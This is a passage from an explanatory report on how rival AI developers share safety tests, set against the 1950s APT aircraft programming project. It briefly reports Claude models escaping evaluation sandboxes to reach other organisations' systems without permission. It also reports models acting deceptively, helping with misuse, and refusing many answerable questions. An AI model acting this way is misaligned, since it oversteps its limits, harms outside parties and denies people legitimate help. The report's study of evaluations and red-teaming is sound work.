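An AI test score has no such outside check, and it depends on the test's settings as well as the model. The tutorial's two examples show several ways the settings can affect a score.

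The capture-the-flag example allows three submissions. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task with one submission. If submissions were independent, its chance of solving the task within three would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Real submissions are not independent, because the model may learn from a failure or repeat the same mistake, so the actual chance could be higher or lower.

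**Budget.** The same example stops after 30 messages. If the instructions take two messages and each step takes two more, one for the model's command and one for the result, the model has about 14 steps. A capable model could fail only because it needed more steps. Inspect also lets users limit time, cost and the amount of text a model processes or produces.

Another question in `security_guide` asks which attributes to set on cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, and the expected answer names three. The prompt tells the model to reply in a few words, so it may give only two. Whether it passes then depends on how strictly the grader reads the marking guidance. Suppose half of a model's answers are truly correct. A strict grader that accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones would report a score of 41 per cent, while a lenient grader that accepts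 98 per cent of correct answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones would report about 57 per cent.

Bugs in the shared software can also distort results. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect lists a fix for blank options that shifted the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. That fault could deny a model credit for choosing the right option. Another fix concerns long replies from Google's Gemini models, which had stopped at an output limit. That fault could lower Gemini's scores without affecting those of competitors' models. A comparable error in APT might ruin a part, but an inspector with a gauge would have a good chance of finding it. An error in an AI test may be harder to spot because the wrong score can look plausible.

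Inspect partly protects against this by logging the whole exchange, so a researcher can read the failed answers and look for the cause. It can also use a language model to search the logs for refusals or badly configured environments. These checks can distinguish a model that refused a task from one that tried and failed, but they also rely on judgement, and the reviewing model can be wrong too.

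Developers could agree to publish their settings with every score, or to run one fixed configuration on all their models. The second option is easy in Inspect, which can run a set of tasks on several models with a single command. But identical settings can still favour one model over another. Inspect can test a model inside Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, three programs that let models carry out software work. Each company may have trained its models to work best with its own program. If testers use the same program for every model, they may underestimate some models. If they choose the best program for each model, they come closer to measuring its maximum ability, but they can't be sure how much of a difference in scores comes from the models.

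APT's users also had to adapt to different equipment, and the postprocessor changed the speed or added points to suit each machine. Every machine had to produce the same part to the same tolerance, so users could tell when the postprocessor had adapted enough. AI developers have no comparable measure of when they have adapted a test enough to a particular model.

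## What have competing AI developers built or run together so far?

Competing AI developers have exchanged warnings about threats, tested each other's models, paid outside specialists to write tests, and released test tools for others to use. Frontier developers are not known to have written a public test suite for severe risks together, the way the aircraft makers wrote APT. The closest match is AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that staff of several competing companies helped write, but it tests the general safety of AI products.

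### The Frontier Model Forum

When four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they promised shared resources for testing, including a public library on AI research, standards, safety and evaluation, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six.

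Since then the Frontier Model Forum has mainly produced guidance. Its *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, has 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Several deal with evaluations, including how to classify them, assess dangerous capabilities and use outside assessors. The list contains no common test suite, either for general use or for a single risk such as cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

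The Frontier Model Forum's guidance has become more specific. In February 2026 the Forum published its first technical report on a single type of risk, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). In July it addressed language coverage in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Members could easily divide the work of translating and checking test items, much as the aircraft makers divided APT's programming. So far the Forum has published advice on such tests but no shared set of translated items.

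One possible reason is that the Frontier Model Forum is small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). But the AIA relied on its members' programmers to write APT, and AI developers could lend staff in the same way.

The Frontier Model Forum's members have shared more sensitive material in private. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It also reported that the Forum had used the agreement to develop "related evaluation datasets" for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security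 that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

These datasets may be the closest that frontier developers have come to writing safety test items together. But the Forum did not say in its update who wrote them, how many items they contain or which members use them. Its list of publications through July 2026 has no entry for them, though it hoped to share more later in the year. Secrecy makes sense for items that could help an attacker, or that would lose their value if models were trained on them. It also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the members built a common test or pooled examples they each already had.

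### Tests that rivals paid others to write

The Forum's founders have paid for other tests through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that they set up with philanthropic donors in late 2023. One grant went to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which wrote the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. With another grant, the company Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on the misuse of bacteria. At the end of 2025 it had not released them, pending a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

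SecureBio reports that five rival developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, have cited its tests in their risk policies or in model cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. The companies did not have to agree on a design for these tests, since SecureBio had already chosen one.

The Forum also helped to pay for a laboratory trial, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted, over eight weeks, five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet. The others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the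 safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

Four of the 77 participants with access to the models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The difference was not significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with the models and 19 per cent without. With so few successes, they calculated that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that the models were a hindrance, to 2.62.

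The trial's result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. A 2026 model recommended the right materials and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. Active Site, which ran the trial, has since worked on a new study of novices, according to *Active Site*, a MATS page for prospective research fellows.

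Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about the design but did not give them authority over it. The funders had more influence over publication, which needed the approval of an advisory board of outside experts. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on that board.

For these biological tests, the rivals provided money and outsiders designed the evaluations. This is nearly the reverse of APT, in which the rivals supplied the programmers and the government paid for coordination. An outsider has less reason than a developer to write a test that the developer's model will pass, although an outsider that depends on the industry for grants isn't fully independent.

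In late 2026, one outside tester, SecureBio, began regularly running BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, on models from ten developers. The prompts measure how often a model refuses hazardous requests and how often it answers harmless ones. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts to answering 57 per cent. A developer that tested its model only at release would have missed this change.

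SecureBio also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026 and received preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early variant, which ran without the separate programs that screen for biological risks, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test, as the variants with full safeguards already had. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Because the testing involved only one developer and one tester, OpenAI could respond without its competitors' agreement.

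Companies and governments have also launched joint biosecurity projects. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British lab with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The lab's stated purpose is to use AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats, rather than to test the companies' models.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

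In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It accessed the Claude models through the same programming interface that Anthropic's customers use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

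OpenAI's tests covered four subjects:

| Subject | What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did about as well as o3 or slightly better |
| Jailbreaking | Whether cleverly worded prompts can get round a model's safety training | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
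| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts when it cannot look them up | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more |
| Scheming | Whether a model acts deceptively in scenarios that tempt it to | Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates |

In one test of instruction hierarchy, a user tried to trick the model into revealing a secret password. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores, so the test could not distinguish between them. In one of the jailbreaking tests, the automatic grader made mistakes. Once OpenAI accounted for these, the Claude models performed about as well as o3.

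Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test for misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

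The ranking of o4-mini depended heavily on the test. In OpenAI's tests, it resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude models, but Anthropic found it among the models more willing to help with misuse. A reader who saw only one company's results could have misjudged its overall safety.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. In one test, for example, OpenAI gave Claude a series of prompts that its red-teamers had written by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The Claude models did very well, but they may have had other weaknesses that these prompts did not test. OpenAI also said it had designed the scenarios to be difficult, so they could not be used to estimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

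The exercise was more like the April 1957 meeting, where the aircraft companies' programmers compared their methods before agreeing on a joint system, than like the writing of APT itself. OpenAI reported after the exchange that the tests had been fairly easy to run, but that more standardisation and general test software would make future rounds easier. The two companies do not appear to have written a test together since then.

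Such an exchange also requires each company to let a competitor use its models. In the month the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from using its tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A developer that loses access to a competitor's model can no longer test it, even if it still has all its test items, whereas an aircraft maker that fell out with a competitor could still use its own copy of APT.

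No published repeat of the exercise is known. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on AI safety for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. That work might include more testing of each other's models, but Lehane's statement does not show that it does. The three companies also hoped to launch SAFA, their planned standards body, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

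### AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops benchmarks, released version 0.5 of its safety benchmark in 2024. While producing it, the team found problems that could have given people a false sense of safety, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to solve these problems in version 1.0, which MLCommons named AILuminate. Over the following months, they discovered many more problems, some of which had no known solution.

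APT's 1958 field trial also exposed faults, which led to a better system. Faults in a safety benchmark are harder to notice because the benchmark can run without errors and still give an unsafe product a good score.

Version 1.0 covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, while MLCommons keeps another set secret for official tests. Automated graders judge the responses, and each AI system receives one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent".

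The benchmark mainly measures how well a system avoids giving harmful responses, not the limits of what it can do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might still earn a good grade by refusing to.

AILuminate has the clearest evidence of joint authorship by competitors of any known case. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists contributors from Meta and Google DeepMind, which both develop frontier models, and from the chip makers NVIDIA and Qualcomm. Other contributors worked at universities, the research organisation RAND, NASA and the European Commission's AI Office. The list does not show whether these employers assigned their staff to the project or relied on the results when deciding whether to release a model.

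### Petri, a tool that one developer gave away

Anthropic first developed Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) on its own. A researcher describes a situation to investigate, and an AI agent creates a conversation around it, playing the user and simulating any tools the tested model tries to use. Petri then scores and summarises the model's behaviour. Anthropic says this lets researchers test many ideas about a model with only minutes of hands-on work for each.

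In early tests of Petri, Anthropic used 111 starting instructions on 14 leading models and found cases of deception and of models helping with misuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri was also used in the collaboration with OpenAI. This may mean only that Anthropic ran it on OpenAI's models, and it doesn't show that OpenAI adopted the tool for its own release decisions.

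In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. By then Anthropic had used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0, released with the handover, works with Bloom, another of Anthropic's open-source tools. Bloom examines chosen behaviours in more depth than Petri, which covers a wide range.

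The new version also has an add-on called Dish, which addresses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic says Dish can run a test with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. This makes the test harder to recognise, but the tester needs those materials for each model, and a competitor might not be willing to share them.

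Petri's history resembles what would have happened in 1957 if Boeing had completed its library of routines and given it to the other companies. They might have had a working tool much sooner, but they would have had to accept a design that was harder to expand.

Anthropic's handover of Petri has a closer parallel in APT's history, when MIT passed its coordinating role to a group of the companies that used the system. Anthropic instead chose Meridian Labs, an independent organisation that does not compete with other AI developers, which should make it easier for them to contribute. Unless they do, Petri will remain a tool developed by one company, although Meridian Labs now manages it.

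### Which case comes closest to APT?

The main cases differ in what the developers shared and in how much of the work they did together:

| Case | Layer | How rivals cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Forum guidance and information-sharing agreement | Institution | Worked out common advice and exchanged warnings |
| Forum evaluation datasets | Test items | May have written them together, but the authorship is unclear |
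| Virology Capabilities Test | Test items | Helped to pay an outside organisation, then adopted its work |
| Laboratory trial | Test items | Helped to pay outside researchers, who tested three rivals' models |
| OpenAI and Anthropic exercise | Access to models | Ran their own tests on each other's models |
| AILuminate | Test items, with grading software and an institution | Staff from rival companies wrote it with outside researchers |
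| Petri | Software | One company wrote it and offered it to the others |

AILuminate matches APT best because people from rival companies contributed to one shared product under an organisation none of them owned. Unlike APT, it had many authors from outside industry, and it tests products for a wide range of hazards instead of focusing on the most dangerous capabilities. If the Forum's members each wrote part of its evaluation datasets and now all use the result, those datasets would be a closer match on both points.

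Even then, the companies would depend on one another less than the aircraft makers did. Convair's temporary withdrawal in 1957 put all of APT at risk, but if one company failed to deliver its share of a 1,000-item test, the others could still use the remaining items. This makes a set of test items easier for rivals to write together than APT was. It also makes it easier for a company to leave out the items its own model would be most likely to fail.

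## Why did rivals pool the work, and what did government add?

A company could leave the APT Project, as Convair's San Diego plant briefly did, so the project had to give its members reasons to stay. Ross set out those reasons in the 1959 manual. The Air Force strengthened them by paying for MIT's work and by buying many of the machines that needed programs.

### What the companies expected to gain

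The AIA had formed its Subcommittee for Numerical Control to study how the technology would affect the industry and whether common standards were possible, so the members were interested in compatibility before MIT told them about APT. According to Ross, MIT's design appealed to them partly because it could serve different kinds of director, which meant the companies could agree on one language without buying the same machine tools.

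The firms also wanted to avoid paying for the same work many times, and Ross doubted that more than a few of them could have built a complete system alone. The programmers estimated that the work would take 56 man-months. Ten firms working separately would have needed 560 in total, but if they split one joint project equally, each would contribute less than six. Even if the labour quadrupled, as the schedule did, each firm's share would have been about 22 man-months, less than half the original estimate for one firm working alone.

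Members could usually choose their own tasks. Ross wrote that a company's assignment was often work it would have done anyway. By doing it through the project, the company could build on existing programs and get suggestions from other members. He concluded that every participant was "virtually guaranteed" to gain more than it put in.

Ross wrote this while encouraging companies to join, and the bargain was less attractive to the most advanced firms. Boeing had nearly finished its own library of routines, so joining meant helping competitors catch up. But because Boeing sold aircraft rather than control tapes, it could give up a small advantage in its workshops in return for other companies' routines.

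### What the Air Force paid for and what it bought

The Air Force's contract with MIT covered research, coordination and the printing of the first manuals. All the members needed this work, but none had much reason to pay for it alone. The manual describes the companies' own contributions as voluntary. The Air Force may still have paid for some of them indirectly, since military contracts often reimbursed manufacturers' expenses.

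The Air Force also created demand by buying numerically controlled machine tools for its contractors' plants, more than 100 of them according to the historian David Noble. The military was the aircraft industry's main customer in the 1950s, so a company that learned to use these machines could expect plenty of work for them.

The Air Force does not seem to have required APT in these early years. Ross's general survey of the project mentions no requirement. The manual carries a notice that its contents do not represent the Air Force's recommendations, but government-funded reports often carried such notices. Northrop's choice of a Bendix computer is better evidence, because the company was then preparing to build the T-38 for the Air Force.

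The machine purchases created demand for a way to program them, and several companies could already meet it with their own software. A shared system was easier to choose because the Air Force was already paying MIT, a neutral party, to organise one through its research contract. Without the machines, however, MIT might have produced another demonstration that few companies had an urgent reason to use.

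### Do AI developers have the same reasons?

AI developers can also save money by sharing tests. Few companies would want to run their own laboratory trial, like the one the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, for every question about biological risk. Shared tests would make their results comparable as well.

The strongest parallel with APT is the software that isolates a model during a test. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar failures. A more secure test environment would protect every developer that used it, without making any developer's model look worse.

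Test items are harder to share than APT was because they can count against the companies that write them. Suppose a new test has a one-in-five chance of finding a problem that takes 60 days to fix. A developer that adopts the test alone faces an average delay of 12 days, while its competitors face none. If they all adopt it, they face similar risks and none falls behind on average. But each could still gain time by quietly dropping the test or making it easier, whereas an aircraft maker that weakened APT would only have hurt itself.

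Developers can still benefit from a demanding test. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, for example, probably spared OpenAI a worse problem later. But a developer bears the cost of a delay, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people outside the company, so it may test less than the public would want.

No single customer dominates the AI market as the military dominated the aircraft industry. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. The largest developers earned billions of dollars that year. If the Pentagon required a particular safety test, a developer could give up the contract and keep most of its business.

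The federal government would have more influence if all its departments bought AI under the same conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on a plan to make federal purchases depend on an assessment of the model. It warned that how well the rule worked would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. It also questioned the plan's reliance on a new industry of private assessors. It thought the government might do the job faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

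### What governments do now

Governments already test frontier models under agreements with individual developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the American institute and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

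Such agreements let a government run the same tests on competing models without asking the companies to work together, which may reduce the need for a test that the developers write themselves. They also give each company a reason to care about the government's methods. Developers could respond by helping to improve those methods, though the agreements alone do not require it.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported. Like the individual agreements, these reviews could give several developers the same examiner. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, so the order creates only weak demand for a shared test.

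On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, a two-page agreement on the safety of frontier models. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is listed as SpaceX, its owner, in later White House statements. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

Each signatory company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it created no new legal requirements.

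In early December, the companies set deadlines for these commitments: 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for their safety controls. They only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

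The accord creates demand for auditors, but not yet for a shared test. Each company could hire a different auditor and agree with it on a different method. Even a common auditor would need tests good enough for the latest models. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The regular meetings on standards are probably the part of the accord most like the AIA subcommittee, and could eventually lead the signatories to a common method.

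Some states now require disclosure. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to publish evidence about it, which the state can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment for this to work. A shared test would make the companies' evidence easier to compare, but a company can comply by describing a test that only it uses.

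### Would the bills in Congress create more demand?

Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would go further than the accord. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares who would do the testing and how strict the rules would be. The last column below is an assessment of what those differences would mean for a shared test.

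| Bill | Who would test | Main requirement | Demand for a shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Moderate, because assessors could still use different methods |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | Strong, because the government would need comparable evidence from different assessors |
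| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with safety standards set by the government | Strong, but the government might write the tests itself |

The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the proposals have changed. Its July 2026 version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). It imposed heavier duties on the developers that spent the most on AI. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte welcomed this focus on large spenders because it would spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork. The focus would also make a shared test easier to organise, since only a few companies would have to agree on it.

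The July text defined a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, with a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan listed the kinds of incident that counted, including help with chemical or biological weapons. With such a definition, all assessors would look for the same danger, but they could still disagree about whether a model that solves, say, 60 per cent of a set of virology problems could contribute to such an event. They would also need the same test items and the same rule for interpreting the score.

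Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill's market for private assessors would take years to establish, while its limits on state laws would start at once. The group also complained that developers could still decide to release models that posed a serious threat. Trahan's revised version gives the government power to block a model and leaves stronger state laws in place. It still relies on independent assessors, so the concern about delay remains.

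Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require a company to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would give developers a strong reason to accept the tests used to decide approval, even without a dominant customer. The requirement could also encourage a company to look for the most lenient assessor. The regulator could limit this by requiring all assessors to use some of the same tests.

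The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts to comment on the text. Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trump had told reporters almost the opposite when he signed the accord, saying that AI companies should police themselves.

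Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them to the public. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities. To enforce such a limit, it would need tests whose results could be compared over time as well as between companies. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and developers might release several new generations of models by then.

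The Air Force's purchases gave aircraft makers a reason to develop software but let them choose the system. The SAFE AI Act would leave AI developers much less choice. They might still write parts of the government's tests, because they know their own models best, but they would be helping a regulator instead of building a tool for themselves.

### Could antitrust law get in the way?

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law in 1957 and today, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including agreements between competitors. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself, but they judge most joint projects by the "rule of reason", weighing any harm to competition against the benefits.

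In 1957 no statute generally protected joint research by large companies from antitrust suits, but APT raised little antitrust concern. Its members made no agreement on aircraft prices or on how many aircraft to build. They could use other programming systems, and companies outside the AIA could join. No antitrust case against the project is known.

Joint work on safety could cause more trouble. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and four car makers over a shared research programme on exhaust pollution. It alleged that the companies had used the programme to avoid competing to install better equipment. The defendants settled without a trial. The car makers' incentives resembled those of AI developers more than the aircraft makers' did, because cleaner exhausts added to a manufacturer's costs while many of the benefits went to other people. AI developers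 could similarly agree on a test so easy that none of their models would fail it.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 made legitimate joint research less risky. It requires courts to judge such projects by antitrust law's rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, a private plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. Congress extended these protections to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004. The 2004 change protects an organisation that follows open and balanced procedures, but does not give the companies taking part the same protection.

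A joint project to write test software or test items would fit well within what the 1984 Act counts as research. An agreement not to release any model that fails the tests is legally riskier, because it restricts what the members sell. The Act excludes many agreements of that kind from its protection. A court might still find the agreement lawful, but the developers could not defend it simply by arguing that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected such an argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

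A shared test can also shut out a competitor that had no part in writing it. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer of gas burners to sue a trade association that had refused to give its product a seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal. AI developers could reduce this danger by publishing their methods where safe, letting outsiders comment, and using independent examiners. SAFA would raise the same concerns if its members' customers began to insist on its approval.

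Federal agencies have been more relaxed about exchanges of security information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advised companies that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

A bill introduced in July 2026 would make it easier for AI developers to share information about security threats and coordinate their responses. Its sponsors were particularly concerned about distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour. It could help developers exchange jailbreaks or warnings about attacks, but permission to share warnings would not allow them to agree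 on when to release a model.

The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). His involvement may reassure companies that attend its meetings, but it does not exempt them from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

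Developers would have less to fear if Congress or a regulator set the release rules. Each company would then be following the law rather than a private agreement with its competitors. The companies could still pool their work on the tests, while the government decided how a failed test would affect a model's release.

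## Who made the decisions, and what did each member have to give?

The AIA's Numerical Control Panel approved the APT Project Directive at a meeting in Atlanta in March 1959, nine months after MIT had handed over coordination. The directive, which fills four typed pages at the back of the 1959 manual, set out who could make which decisions, what each company had to contribute, and how a company could lose its place in the project.

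### The panel, the group and the Coordinator

The panel was the renamed subcommittee that had voted for the joint effort in 1957. It kept control of the project's organisation and procedures, and only it could amend the Directive. It also appointed the APT Project Coordinating Group, whose members all had to represent AIA member companies. The group settled technical questions, called meetings and kept the lists of who received information. It answered to the panel, though their work overlapped because the group also made policy for the project.

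The Coordinator, whom the panel appointed, chaired the group and held much of the daily authority. The Coordinator assigned work and made sure that people writing connected programs had enough information to keep them compatible. If two proposals for changing APT conflicted, or two companies wanted to carry out the same proposal in different ways, the Coordinator arbitrated. The Coordinator also kept the master set of program cards, with a copy "in a place secure from accident", and announced official changes.

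The Directive limited what companies could expect in return. The Coordinator did not have to find the faults in their part programs or pay to travel to their plants, and they could not hold the Coordinator responsible for errors in APT. The Coordinator only had to use "normal and reasonable diligence" in checking what the project released. Without this protection, an employee of one aircraft maker would have had good reason to refuse the job, because a competitor could have blamed him for a ruined wing part.

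Under MIT, the project had a neutral referee while the basic design was still open to argument. It no longer had one once the Coordinator had to come from an AIA member company. The members could accept a competitor's rulings partly because the stakes were low. A company that lost an argument might end up with a clumsier program than the one it had proposed, but it could still sell aircraft.

Companies outside the AIA could join on the same terms as members, but they could not sit on the Coordinating Group. The Directive has no voting rules and no appeals procedure.

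### One programmer, full time

Any corporation, or a division of one, could join if an executive applied in writing and assigned a competent programmer to the project full time. Ross wrote in the manual that the project wanted one full-time person, not two people working half time. The programmer represented the company, took on assignments, reported on progress, helped test the results and updated the documentation. The company also paid the AIA the cost of the materials it received, but the Directive mentions no membership fee.

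Only about half of that person's time went into new work. The Coordinating Group estimated from experience that a quarter would go to upkeep, which meant installing and checking revisions to the plant's own copy of APT. Another quarter would go to liaison, such as explaining the system to colleagues, collecting their suggestions and helping with training.

If *n* plants each met the minimum, they would therefore produce *n*/2 person-years of new work a year. The fourteen plants that contributed to the first complete version would produce seven person-years, plus three and a half for upkeep and three and a half for liaison. Seven person-years is 84 person-months, 50% more than the programmers estimated in 1957 for the entire first system.

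Each plant gave half a person-year of new work and could use all seven person-years. Even if only a quarter of the new work was useful to it, a plant received 1.75 person-years' worth in return for its half. This calculation leaves out the labour of fitting the pieces together, which had been considerable in the first version, and treats all members as equally productive. Ross expected a new member's programmer to spend all the available time at first learning the system, so new members would have added little for a while.

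Many plants gave more than the minimum. The manual lists 55 programmers, five at MIT and 50 at 23 plants belonging to 15 firms. Convair's San Diego plant had five, while eleven plants had one each. This list is longer than the list of contributors to the first version, probably because it includes newer members. It also includes a company outside the aircraft industry, Union Carbide's nuclear company at Oak Ridge. If each plant had given one full-time person, the 23 plants would have produced eleven and a half person-years of new work a year. The actual figure is unknown because the list doesn't show how much time each person gave.

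### Work that both sides could accept

Programmers only had to accept "mutually agreeable" assignments, so the Coordinator could not force a company to do work it did not want. This made membership attractive but left nobody responsible for unpopular jobs. Ross thought there would probably always be a backlog of improvements that no one was free to write. He saw this as an advantage for new companies, which could pick a task from the backlog once their programmers knew the system.

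One Coordinator could not follow all the technical detail, so some of the larger and more experienced companies became "sponsor companies", each of which coordinated the other members' assignments in one area. The Directive does not mention this arrangement, which Ross called informal. It probably gave the companies that contributed most the greatest influence over the design, without any formal rule that their votes counted for more.

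The Coordinating Group could end a company's participation by written notice if it thought the company was not meeting its obligations. This was a mild punishment, since the company would presumably have kept the program cards it already had. A company could lose its place for failing to provide a programmer, reports or documentation, but not for making bad aircraft parts.

### Hassabis proposes a standards body

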